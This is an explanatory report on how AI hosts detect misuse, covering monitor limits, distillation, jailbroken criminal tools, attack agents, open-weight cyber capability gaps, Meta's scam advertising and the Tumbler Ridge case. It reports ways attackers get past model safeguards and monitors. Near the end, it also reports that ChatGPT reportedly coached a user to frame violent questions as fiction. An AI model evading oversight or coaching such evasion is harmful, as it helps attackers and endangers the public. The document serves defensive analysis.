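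Sun and colleagues also tested existing kinds of defence, allowing each to refuse at most 1% of these innocent requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. The best method within both limits stopped only about 2% of attacks on the main test set. Their version of the 2026 monitor by Brown and colleagues stopped almost none. This is compatible with Brown and colleagues' own results, because they hid their attacks among mostly unrelated work and their monitor refused more of that work, while Sun and colleagues deliberately chose innocent people who wanted exactly what the attacker wanted. Real traffic probably contains both kinds of innocent request.

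### Do real attackers meet the proof's conditions?

The proof assumes that the attacker can get accounts the host cannot connect, and that no single request reveals the attack. It also assumes that innocent users want the same answers and arrive in ways that look the same. The stronger result about retries further assumes that an attacker who is refused loses only that attempt.

Most attackers in the published cases don't meet the first condition. Alibaba's accounts had similar payment methods and sent the same instruction. The advertising agency behind about 70 fake news websites ran them all from one account. But hosts can publish only cases they have solved, so attackers whose accounts can't be linked would be missing from the reports even if such attackers were common.

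Stolen keys come closest to meeting the condition, and in one respect they are worse for the host than the proof assumes. In the proof, the host's best defence is to trust familiar accounts and be suspicious of new ones, but a stolen key comes from a familiar account with a real company's payment history and years of honest use.

Innocent people want the same answers as attackers in programming and in much of biology. They are less likely to want the same unusual combination of answers, but the host sees the combination only if it has linked the accounts. Hosts often do more than refuse a request. They may also close the account, so retrying takes another account and perhaps another payment card. This is a serious obstacle for an attacker with a few fake accounts, but not for a reseller that already has thousands.

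The proof also covers only what a host can work out from its own traffic before it answers. Sun and colleagues accept that it does not cover outside evidence that arrives later, such as a victim's report of an attack or a computer seized by police that contains all the answers. They list other exceptions, including reliable identity checks, a real cost for each new account, and control over how customers use the answers. For example, a host might run the code a model writes only on its own restricted computers and never give the customer the code.

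### Attackers who use several providers

Even a host that links all of an attacker's accounts on its own platform sees only the part of the attacker's work done there. OpenAI could not tell whether the phishing group UTA0388 had carried out its plan to automate its attacks with DeepSeek. Besides Claude, the Chinese dating-app studio used one model to suggest its workers' replies and another to produce profile pictures. The company that supplied the picture model could have examined every request without finding a deceptive message.

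Attackers also switch providers when one becomes difficult to exploit. Zhipu, another Chinese developer that Anthropic accuses of distillation, wanted examples of advanced computer-security work to train its own model. Anthropic's safeguards on Fable made this hard, so Zhipu's employees switched to Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, both of which they thought had weaker safeguards. Anthropic could see the switch from Fable to Opus, but it could see the use of the other company's model only because Zhipu used Opus to grade that model's answers.

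Hosts could catch more of this abuse by warning each other. Suppose an attacker needs 100 requests and sends 25 to each of four hosts, which each have a 5% chance of catching each harmful request. Each host then has a 72% chance of noticing the attacker, so on average about one of the four never does. But the chance that at least one notices is 99.4%, and if that host can warn the others in time, the attacker gains almost nothing by using four. This assumes that the others can recognise the same customer from the warning.

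### Sharing between AI companies

Most of the known successes came from one company warning another about a particular case, as when OpenAI warned another company about the customer behind the political campaign in Kenya. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, announced that its members had signed a broader agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The announcement covers what members may exchange, but it is not evidence of how many attackers they have caught that way.

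Experience elsewhere suggests that sharing simple lists would help only a little. Pooled IP addresses would have blocked only a small share of the abuse on Google's services, and they soon went out of date. Resellers' residential connections change just as easily. A description of how an operation behaves may last longer. If Alibaba's software had sent its fixed instruction to several companies, any of them could have searched for it, at least until Alibaba changed the wording.

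Sharing can also harm innocent customers. A host that passes on a customer's requests may reveal confidential work, and a mistaken accusation could lock someone out of every major model. Companies can reduce both risks by sharing account details and patterns instead of whole conversations, and by treating a warning as a reason to investigate. Some providers will never take part. MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu run their own AI services, and Anthropic would be very unlikely to warn them about accounts it believes are theirs.

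### Identity checks

When Anthropic sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, it can require the account's user to prove their identity, and it bans users who fail. Its description of this system gives no figures for how many people it has asked or how many attackers have passed. Checking only suspicious accounts spares most customers from sending identity documents to an AI company, but it misses accounts disguised well enough not to look suspicious.

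An identity check makes each new account more expensive, which matters most to attackers who need many accounts. Alibaba's 25,000 accounts averaged about 1,150 exchanges each. If each account had cost $10, they would have cost $250,000 in total, or less than one cent per exchange. Suppose an identity check raised the price to $100 per account, and better detection closed each account after 100 exchanges. The same campaign would then have needed 288,000 accounts costing $28.8 million, or $1 per exchange. Because the effects of the two measures multiply, a host that invests in only one gets much less for its money.

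The same measures would hardly hinder an extortionist. Someone who needs 500 exchanges would have to spend $500 on five accounts, while one Russian-speaking criminal in Anthropic's report wanted between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for the data from a single break-in.

That criminal also knew how to defeat identity checks. The criminal's software automatically opened accounts on currency exchanges and online marketplaces and completed the verification steps. A separate scheme sent victims to a fake verification page that passed everything they entered to the real service, and the criminal took over the session once the victims had verified their real identities. A model host that relied on similar checks would face similar tricks. Such checks would also have missed the activist with the stolen keys, because the keys belonged to real customers who could have passed them.

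Brown and colleagues suggest that hosts could use the identity checks banks already do, by looking at who is behind a payment. Customers would not have to submit identity documents again, and hosts would be able to link accounts that share a bank account or card. This approach is weaker against resellers with stolen cards and against a shell company like MiniMax's, which may be properly registered and have a real bank account.

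### Trusted access for sensitive abilities

A host can instead ask for proof of identity and purpose only from customers who want access to its riskiest capabilities. Anthropic favours such trusted-access programmes for advanced biology, and says other developers have taken similar steps.

A programme like this comes close to meeting the conditions in the proof by Sun and colleagues. A host that admits 2,000 laboratories knows which requests come from each one and can have specialists read those that look worrying. Bans are also more effective, because a laboratory can't quickly return under a new identity.

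The results so far are encouraging but limited. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which are not open to the general public, but has counted well over 100 million exchanges in attempts to distil its public models. The Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all failed. These results do not prove that the restrictions would stop a more capable attacker, or that Anthropic would detect one who got past them.

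Restricted access also gives criminals a shorter list of places to attack. The Russian-speaking criminal broke into a company's system for testing AI models and took the keys the company used to access several AI providers' models. The criminal then used the same servers to attack about 30 AI companies in four days. Anthropic reports that other groups have targeted vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes, hoping to reach restricted models. Every partner a host admits needs keys and has to protect them as well as the host protects its own.

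Trusted access mainly disadvantages people who have good reasons for wanting access but no well-known institution behind them, such as independent researchers, new companies and scientists in countries the host does not serve. A host that knows who a customer is may still not know whether to allow the work. One researcher used Claude to build a collection of venom toxins and software for redesigning them, with the stated aim of finding new painkillers. The work was also part of a state-supported programme in a country about which international assessments have raised concerns over this class of toxins. Anthropic banned the account for using Claude from an unsupported region, so it did not have to decide whether the research itself was acceptable.

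## Open-weight models: which views are lost and which remain

Vetting customers keeps a capability away from criminals only until somebody publishes an open-weight model that has it. The developer of such a model can't see what people do with their copies, ban anyone or take the model back. Other companies can often still see some of the abuse. Few people own a computer large enough to run the best open-weight models, so most have to rent one from a hosting company, and most abuse has to reach a victim, often through another company's service.

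### Three ways to run an open-weight model

The most private way to use an open-weight model is to run it on one's own computer. Nobody else sees the requests or the answers, and a record of the download reveals little when many people have downloaded the same file. The main obstacle is memory. A model with 14 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, needs about 7 gigabytes and runs on a good gaming computer. A model with 700 billion parameters needs about 350 gigabytes, or at least five data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes each, which a state agency can buy but a fraudster working from a flat usually can't.

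A fraudster who doesn't own the hardware to run an open-weight model can rent it by the hour. The computing provider then sees who pays, where the customer connects from, how many processors are running, and which internet addresses they contact. It doesn't normally look at what the software is doing, and many customers would leave if it did. From outside, a rented machine that writes romance scams looks much the same as one that answers questions about deliveries. If the machine also attacks other computers, the provider will get complaints, but a careful attacker avoids this by running the model in one place and attacking from another.

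Sending requests to a company that already runs the model is simpler still. That company, whether the developer or another that offers the same weights, can see whatever a model host can see. In June 2025 Google identified malware called PROMPTSTEAL, which the Russian state-backed group APT28 was using. The program posed as an image generator while querying a model through Hugging Face's API for commands to run on the victim's computer. To keep those requests from passing through Hugging Face, the group would have needed a model on its own server. Each infected computer would then have contacted that server, and an internet provider might have noticed.

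Bans work less well on hosted open-weight models than on closed ones. Only Anthropic and its partners can sell access to Claude, so a customer they ban has to hide who they are to get back in, or use a different model. Many companies in different countries can host the same open-weight model, so a customer banned by one can keep using the model through another.

### What identity checks on computing providers would add

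Governments could make cloud providers check who rents their processors, much as banks check who opens an account. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report some foreigners who train very large models.

An identity check would mainly help link activity to a person, though the provider still could not read any requests. Police who traced an attack to a rented machine would have a name to start from, and a provider could recognise a banned customer who came back. Providers and model hosts could also warn each other about a person instead of an email address.

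The checks would be much less useful for identifying an attacker in advance. Training a large model takes thousands of processors for weeks, and so few customers do this that a provider could ask each of them why. Running a finished model may take five processors for ten hours, which would cost $150 at an illustrative $3 per processor-hour. Students and small companies place orders like that all the time, so no rule based on order size would single out an attacker.

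Criminals could also use the stolen identities and shell companies that already get them past model hosts' checks, or rent from a provider in a country without the rule. The checks would therefore mostly hinder attackers who need a lot of computing power for a long time.

### How far behind the open-weight models are

The leading open-weight models released between January and September 2025 trailed the best closed models by 6 to 10 months on hacking tests. By mid-2026 the gap was 4 to 7 months. Both figures come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026.

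AISI gave each model 70 short tasks in areas such as finding flaws in software and breaking encryption. The tasks ranged from ones suited to a data analyst with little security knowledge to ones suited to an expert with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) per attempt. AISI then looked for an earlier closed model with a similar average score and counted the months between the two releases. GLM-5.2, which Zhipu (also called Z.ai) released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier.

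AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network of about 20 computers. A complete attack required 32 steps and would have taken a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers this result weaker evidence, because it has few such networks and can't tell whether a model stopped because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task. The network also had no defenders. AISI probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the most out of them.

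| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated company network | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's combined cyber index | Best closed models at the time | 6–7 months |

The last row is Barry's later estimate for GLM-5.2's successor, from *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch AI, which published that estimate, puts the average gap in general ability since January 2026 at four months.

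A gap in months does not measure how much weaker an open-weight model is, because closed models sometimes improve suddenly, as they did in April 2026 with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a new open-weight model from Moonshot. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In another test, the American models took full control of the targeted software in about 20 of 41 cases, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

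Still, one of Kimi K3's ten runs completed the whole simulated attack. Someone with a private copy can keep trying without a hosting company seeing the failed attempts. If the true success rate is one in ten, ten runs have a 65% chance of at least one success. In a real company, however, the failed runs might set off alarms.

GLM-5.3 came much closer to the April models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu delayed publishing the weights by two weeks because it thought the model was so good at hacking. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that it could build complete attack programs without human help, as Mythos Preview could. They work at Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu and accuses it of distillation, but CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model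 for cyber work. Epoch AI rates the model lower. Its estimate, counted back from the August release, puts GLM-5.3 level with closed models from before Mythos. Barry's index combines several tests, so a model can match Mythos at building attack programs but be further behind overall.

The closed models have since moved ahead again. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes a harder simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both new models broke into it in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

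Attackers also consider price. At the developers' advertised prices for hosted access, a long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker who wants to pay $1.19 therefore has to send every request to DeepSeek.

### Abuse that does not need the best model

For much abuse, the current gap between closed and open-weight models hardly matters. Once open-weight models reach the level at which closed models first became good enough for a task, anyone with the hardware can do that task privately. Closed models could write a fluent phishing email by early 2023, so open-weight models could do it by now even if they were two years behind. Small private models were enough for the personalised phishing experiment at the German university.

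Skilled attackers can also make good use of a mediocre model. TeamT5, a Taiwanese security company, found that hacking groups linked to the Chinese state had more than doubled their attacks since they began giving routine work to AI. It told Bloomberg that the groups liked DeepSeek's models because they were cheap and fairly capable and had few safeguards (carried by NDTV as *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*). TeamT5 had seen no attacks that used the stronger Kimi K3, which it thought was too expensive for hackers to run.

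The gap matters more for abilities that are still new than for writing phishing text, where a month's delay has almost no value. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, used GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox between Mozilla publishing a security fix and users receiving it. The model studied the published fixes, worked out which flaws they repaired, and built web pages that could steal files from anyone who visited them. The attacks worked against six recent versions of the browser and cost about $1,000 in computing. Every month in which only closed models can do this gives Mozilla more time to speed up the delivery of its fixes.

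### What attackers choose

Attackers say they want private models more often than investigators find them using one. In June, the security company ReliaQuest (2026), which monitors criminal forums, reported that criminals' preference had shifted towards open-weight models without safeguards, such as versions of Qwen and Mistral. Forum members complained that commercial models refused too many requests or cut them off mid-job. ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* describes threads devoted to ranking uncensored models.

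The same forums also have a market in access to commercial models. One seller offered accounts from programmes that OpenAI and Anthropic run for vetted security professionals, at first for $140 and later for up to $600. ReliaQuest could not verify that the accounts were real, but several forum members asked for one, which suggests that they were not content with Qwen.

Other investigators think commercial models are still more popular. Aaron Walton of the security company Expel said in Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) that hackers were more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT because open-weight models take more skill and computing power. Transmit Security cites a finding by CrowdStrike, another security company, that criminal forums mentioned ChatGPT 550% more often than any other model. That figure measures mentions rather than use, and some of the mentions may well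 be complaints.

Forums are also becoming a poorer source of evidence. Flashpoint (2026) points out that criminals who can run their own models no longer need to buy access from forum sellers or talk to developers there. The people best at hiding from a model host are therefore probably missing from forums too.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had one attacker's own files, which are better evidence than forum talk. The attacker, a Chinese speaker in Zhuhai, sent orders by Telegram to an AI agent that used DeepSeek. In a session on 7 May 2026, the agent looked for servers running Langflow, a program for building AI applications. It found 84 and identified one as vulnerable, but couldn't get in because of how the owner had set it up. The agent then dropped Langflow as not worth the effort, compared ten other kinds of software and chose n8n, an automation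 tool. It probed about 40 of the 25,209 n8n servers it could find in China and found three running vulnerable versions, but couldn't break into them because their forms required a login.

The attacker did better by hand, taking data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems. Across both methods, he tried to break into more than 460 targets. Unit 42 still thinks the AI attacks only narrowly failed, because the agent would have got in if the targets had been configured less carefully. This is fair for the three n8n servers, but nobody can tell from one recovered session how often such an agent would succeed.

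DeepSeek publishes its weights, but this attacker used its hosted API, so DeepSeek could have read the agent's requests, including its reasons for changing targets. The attacker also tried Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and sent those requests through a proxy service to make them harder to trace. Before Unit 42 contacted OpenAI, OpenAI's systems had refused some requests and closed an account that OpenAI believes was the attacker's. Unit 42 found the operation because the agent, following an order sent over Telegram, started a file server in the wrong folder and exposed the attacker's keys, target lists and session logs on the internet.

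TeamT5's evidence is less clear about where the models ran. TeamT5 had scripts and logs from the attacks but could not always identify the model, let alone tell whether the groups had a private copy. Some groups also used American models. One pretended to be an engineer testing security and got Claude Code to help it move through a Taiwanese technology company's network. The doubling of attacks could have other causes, such as new government orders or better detection.

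### "Self-hosted" tools that used Gemini

Some criminals who pay for a private model get access to commercial ones instead. The makers of Xanthorox, a hacking toolkit, advertised it as their own AI, which ran on their own computers and protected customers' privacy. Google Threat Intelligence Group found in early 2026 that it was a collection of free software connected to several commercial AI products, including Gemini. Until Google closed the accounts behind it, the company could read requests that customers had paid to keep private.

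Rapid7, another security company, reports that most criminal AI services similarly depend on tricking commercial models, adapting open-weight ones, or both. In 2025, according to The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*, one tool on a criminal forum turned out to be xAI's model Grok with instructions to ignore its safeguards.

The seller of such a tool is in effect a reseller, so the host still sees the requests. If the seller switches to an open-weight model on a rented machine, the host no longer sees them. Only the seller can then read the requests, and police would have to seize the seller's records to see them.

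### 175,000 servers left open to strangers

An attacker can also use someone else's private model. Ollama, a popular free program for running open-weight models, by default accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. Changing one setting opens it to the whole internet. *Silent Brothers*, a study by the security research group SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 Ollama servers open to the internet in 130 countries over 293 days.

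Most of the servers were online only some of the time. About 23,000 accounted for three-quarters of all sightings, and around 5,000 had both high availability and useful abilities. Nearly half of the servers offered models that could use tools, for example to run code or contact other programs. Most of the models were small and compressed to fit ordinary hardware, so an attacker could use them to write spam but would get much less help with a difficult break-in.

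SentinelLABS counted open servers but did not measure how many criminals used them. It found at least 201 with standard instructions that removed the model's safeguards, though the owners may have done this for their own use. A stranger's requests would use the owner's electricity and slow the machine down, and the owner could read those requests in the server's logs if it kept any.

Who could stop the abuse depends on where the server is. About a third of the servers were at the largest cloud companies, which can contact the customer or disconnect the machine. Another third were on telephone companies' and home networks, where the internet provider can see the connection but has no control over the software. For nearly a fifth, the researchers could not identify the type of network. Anyone who scans the internet can find these servers, as SentinelLABS did, but a scan doesn't detect a model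 on a properly configured home computer.

### Displacement and added use

Criminals may use private models instead of hosted ones, in which case the same abuse continues out of the host's sight (displacement). Or they may use private models for abuse they would not otherwise have committed, which increases the total. A model host can't tell from its own figures which is happening.

Suppose 1,000 criminals use hosted models. When a good open-weight model comes out, 300 of them switch to private copies, and another 200 people take up AI-assisted crime, also with private copies. The hosts see the number of abusers fall by 30%, to 700, while the actual number rises by 20%, to 1,200. If the 300 had given up crime instead and nobody new had started, the hosts would have seen the same fall.

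Counts of downstream attacks or losses are more informative because they include abuse from every source. If a host tightens its rules and banks see no change in fraud, the criminals have probably moved elsewhere. If fraud falls, some of them have stopped or become less effective. These comparisons only work when nothing else changes at the same time, and AI companies release new models and safeguards too often for that.

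Displacing criminals from hosted models can still help defenders. ReliaQuest argues that safeguards don't have to be perfect if they push criminals towards weaker or less reliable models. This argument was stronger when open-weight models were a year behind, and it doesn't apply where a weaker model is good enough, as with a phishing email. The host also loses information when criminals leave, because one who stays can expose a whole organisation by asking the model to tidy up a report.

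### What remains visible, by type of abuse

The table assumes the worst case for defenders, in which the attacker runs a good model entirely on private hardware.

| Type of abuse | Does it pass through a downstream operator? | Is it repeated? | What remains visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass phishing | Yes, the recipients' email providers | Yes, by definition | Senders, links, attachments and complaints |
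| Payment fraud | Yes, usually a bank or card network | Often, because several victims pay into the same account | Payments and receiving accounts, but not the conversation |
| Influence campaigns | Yes, if they use social media | Yes, across accounts and posts | Shared timing, accounts and websites |
| Network intrusion | Yes, the target's network and often its security supplier | Scanning is, but an attack on one chosen target may not be | Scans, logins and the malware's connections |
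| Sexual imagery made without consent | Only when somebody shares it | Sharing may be, but a picture may go to only a few people | Public copies and victims' reports |
| Weapons work | Only when somebody buys materials or equipment | Rarely | A few orders |

Defenders against mass phishing and card fraud lose little when criminals use a private model. Email filters and card scoring worked before anyone could see how criminals wrote their messages, and they still use the same evidence. But defenders do lose some early warnings. In late 2025, Google saw an unidentified group use Gemini to look for particular people's email addresses and account details. Soon afterwards, the group sent phishing messages to all those accounts in a campaign aimed at Ukraine and the defence sector. If the group had used a private model, the messages would still have arrived, but nobody could have learned in advance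 who would get them.

Defenders lose more visibility into authorised payment scams, because a model host may be one of the few companies able to read the scammer's conversation with the victim. If both the model and the messaging app are private, only the victim can tell the bank what the scammer said.

Social media companies can spot fake accounts that post together, whoever wrote the posts. Connecting the posts to the people who ordered them is often harder. Google's staff saw propagandists from China, Iran, Russia and Saudi Arabia prepare material with Gemini in late 2025 but had not found it in circulation. If propagandists used models run privately, investigators would see the posts but not the preparation.

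A network intrusion is visible on the victim's own systems, but there may be very little time to react. In the JadePuffer extortion case of summer 2026, an AI agent rewrote its failed attack code in 31 seconds and continued the attack. The attackers in such cases still make basic mistakes, such as leaving their instructions to the model inside the malware. A security supplier that sees the same server scan hundreds of customers can warn its other customers. The supplier has much less to compare when an espionage group attacks a single company through a flaw that nobody else knows about.

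Running image models privately hides much of the sexual imagery made without consent. A teenager can turn a classmate's photo into a nude on a home computer and send it to three friends through an encrypted app, and there may be no company that can see the picture in readable form. A hosted service would have received the photo and the request, and could have noticed a customer who uploaded pictures of many different women. If the picture later appears on a public website and someone identifies it, the site can remove it and block exact or near copies by comparing digital fingerprints. Each newly generated picture has a new fingerprint, however, and the victim may learn of it long after her classmates do.

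Losing the host's view of traffic could matter most for weapons work. Even weak monitoring can catch an amateur who needs a hundred answers, as the earlier calculation showed, but not if they get those answers from a model they run privately.

How much help today's open-weight models would give such a person is uncertain. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with, and added that people who run the model themselves can get around its safeguards. The comparison didn't measure whether the answers would be useful. Before releasing its open-weight model in August 2025, OpenAI retrained it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reported that the retrained model still did worse than the company's closed model o3. That was reassuring about one model at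 the time, but models have improved greatly since. The 4-to-7-month gap doesn't settle the question either, because AISI measured only hacking and warns against applying the result to other fields.

### The dispute over publishing weights

AISI's main concern is that nobody can reverse a release. A company that discovers a weakness in a hosted model's safeguards can repair it overnight, close the accounts that exploited it or withdraw the model. None of this works for copies already downloaded. Fasano and colleagues add that GLM-5.3's safeguards were poor. In their tests, simple tricks got past them between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude. Better safeguards would deter people who use GLM-5.3 through an honest host but would not stop an attacker who has the weights and knows how to retrain the model.

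People on this side want to keep the most dangerous abilities behind an API long enough for defenders to prepare. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, and the organisations it admitted found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. How much a delay helps depends on how quickly people fix the flaws they find. If they fixed a tenth of the remaining flaws each month, a rate invented for illustration, 66% would be left after four months and 35% after ten, so the shorter delay would leave attackers nearly twice as many flaws to exploit.

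Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* disagreed in June 2026, arguing that restricting one company's model makes little sense once free ones have almost caught up. That may be too hasty, because a six-month restriction has some value if defenders use the time, even if everyone knows it will end.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, went further in early October. He argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April. By then, GLM-5.3's weights had been available for over a month, and he saw little public evidence of the disaster some had predicted. A wave of crippled hospitals or banks would be obvious whichever model had caused it, so this argument doesn't depend on seeing what people do with private models. Within weeks, however, so many serious software flaws became public that people called the month "Black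 October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) mostly stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it. He thought "fine" might be the wrong word for a long and expensive effort to repair the world's software.

He also pointed out that finding a flaw is only one step of an attack. In the Firefox experiment, a criminal would still have to get people to visit the harmful page. An email filter, a search engine or a list of dangerous websites might prevent that.

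Defenders also have reasons to want open-weight models. A hospital can run one on its own computers to analyse an attack without sending patients' records to an AI company. A small security team without a place in a trusted-access programme can use one to test its own software. Nobody can withdraw the model during an emergency or program it to refuse malware questions that a defender needs answered. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to defend itself when OpenAI's test agents attacked it in July 2026. Fasano and colleagues criticise GLM-5.3's release but agree that defenders can also benefit from the model.

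Attackers and defenders don't benefit equally, though. A defender who finds a flaw has to write a fix, test it and get it onto millions of computers, while an attacker needs only some of those computers to be updated late. Open-weight models therefore help defenders most where they can deliver fixes quickly. Mozilla could protect most of the Firefox attack's targets by getting fixes to users before, or very soon after, it publishes them. It can do this without knowing who is running GLM-5.3.

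## Why operators that see abuse may not act, or act against the wrong people

Mozilla loses nothing by protecting Firefox's users quickly, but an operator whose paying customers include criminals can lose revenue by acting against them. The best-documented example is Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and earns nearly all its money from advertising.

### Scam advertisements at Meta

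Late in 2024, Meta's staff projected that advertisements for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of the company's revenue that year, or $16 billion. They also estimated that users saw 15 billion scam advertisements a day, counting only those with clear signs of fraud, and that these brought in about $7 billion a year. Reuters published the figures from internal documents in November 2025. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the investigation.

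Meta had already noticed many of the advertisers responsible. Its automated systems estimate how likely each advertiser is to be a fraudster, but Meta banned only those rated at least 95% likely. If the estimates are accurate, 1,000 advertisers rated at 90% include 900 fraudsters, and this rule lets all 900 keep advertising to avoid banning 100 honest companies. Meta charged suspects below the threshold more to win advertising auctions, which reduced the number of scam advertisements it sold but increased what it earned from each one.

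Users' complaints often made little difference. In 2023 Meta's safety staff estimated that users sent about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these. In one case, a hacker took over the Facebook account of a Canadian air force recruiter and used it to promote a cryptocurrency scam. She estimated that Meta received more than 100 reports before it took the account offline. By then a former colleague had lost C$40,000, and at least four others had fallen for the scam.

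Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the documents gave a selective view. He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements, but gave no corrected figure. He also said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising so far in 2025. The fall in reports is encouraging, but people may also stop reporting scams if nobody responds.

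Meta's experience with Chinese advertisers suggests that detection was not the main obstacle. In 2024 the company calculated that about 19% of its revenue from China came from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned advertising. A dedicated team cut this to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team and resumed admitting new Chinese advertising agencies, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Stone said that the team had always been temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere.

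In May 2025, Meta's staff found 800 accounts that had run $28 million of prohibited ads in a month. Most of the spending came from accounts that Meta gave special protection because large Chinese agencies controlled them. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish those agencies, a colleague replied that it would not, because "the revenue impact is too high". Stone said the figures were not final and Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

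According to the documents, the US Securities and Exchange Commission was already investigating Meta over ads for financial scams. After the first article, two senators asked the commission and the Federal Trade Commission to look into it. In December 2025, the attorney general of the US Virgin Islands sued Meta over scams on its platforms.

### Who bears the loss

Suppose that an advertiser pays an operator *R* a month and, if it is a fraudster, takes *L* from its victims. The operator bears a share *s* of those losses through refunds, fines or users who leave. If the probability of fraud is *p*, banning the advertiser saves the operator money only when

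*p* × *s* × *L* > *R*

With *R* at $1,000 and *L* at $5,000, an operator that bore all the losses would ban anyone whose probability of fraud was above 20%. An operator that bore half would ban only those above 40%. One that bore a fifth or less would never gain by banning anyone, even if it was certain of fraud. The formula leaves out the harm to honest advertisers banned by mistake, which is a good reason to set the threshold somewhat higher.

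Meta's staff made a similar comparison between the fines they expected, up to $1 billion, and the revenue from the scam advertisements with the highest legal risk, which they calculated at $3.5 billion every six months. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not supposed to take actions that cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. That limit, roughly 4% of the $3.5 billion, also had to cover revenue lost when honest advertisements were blocked by mistake. Stone said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

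Card issuers usually have to refund fraud, and British banks became more careful about scams once they had to share the cost of refunds. The British rule does not make a social media company pay, even if the victim found the scam through an advertisement on its platform. A British regulator found that Meta's products had played a part in 54% of payment scam losses in 2023. In November 2025 EU negotiators agreed on payment rules that would make platforms compensate banks for some refunds if the platform knew about fraudulent content and failed to remove it. Such a rule increases *s* without requiring a regulator to decide how certain the operator must be before it bans someone.

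### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge attacker

A model host loses little money by banning one customer, but it also has to decide whether to warn anyone else. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five children and a teacher at a local school before killing herself, according to the German broadcaster DW. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

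O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, described the company's actions in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected her account in June 2025, and staff reviewed it to decide whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not see the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI then required for a referral. She opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for recognising banned users failed to connect to her. OpenAI found the second account only after her name became public.

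OpenAI contacted Canada's federal police, the RCMP, after the shooting, according to *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026). The company's second stated reason for caution was that frequent referrals could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* by Edelson PC, a law firm that is suing OpenAI over another death.

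British Columbia disputes that this was a close decision. In a lawsuit filed in California in September, the province alleges that OpenAI's reviewers recommended telling the RCMP and that the company's leaders refused. No court has tested these claims (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of similar claims by victims and their families, arguing that a court in British Columbia should hear them.

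The province's attorney general said that OpenAI had refused to hand over the conversations, so outsiders can't easily judge the decision. According to The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026), the magazine Mother Jones later reported that, in the conversations, ChatGPT had described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom and had suggested presenting violent questions as fiction to get around its safeguards. If so, OpenAI had a problem with its model's answers as well as with its decision about the police.

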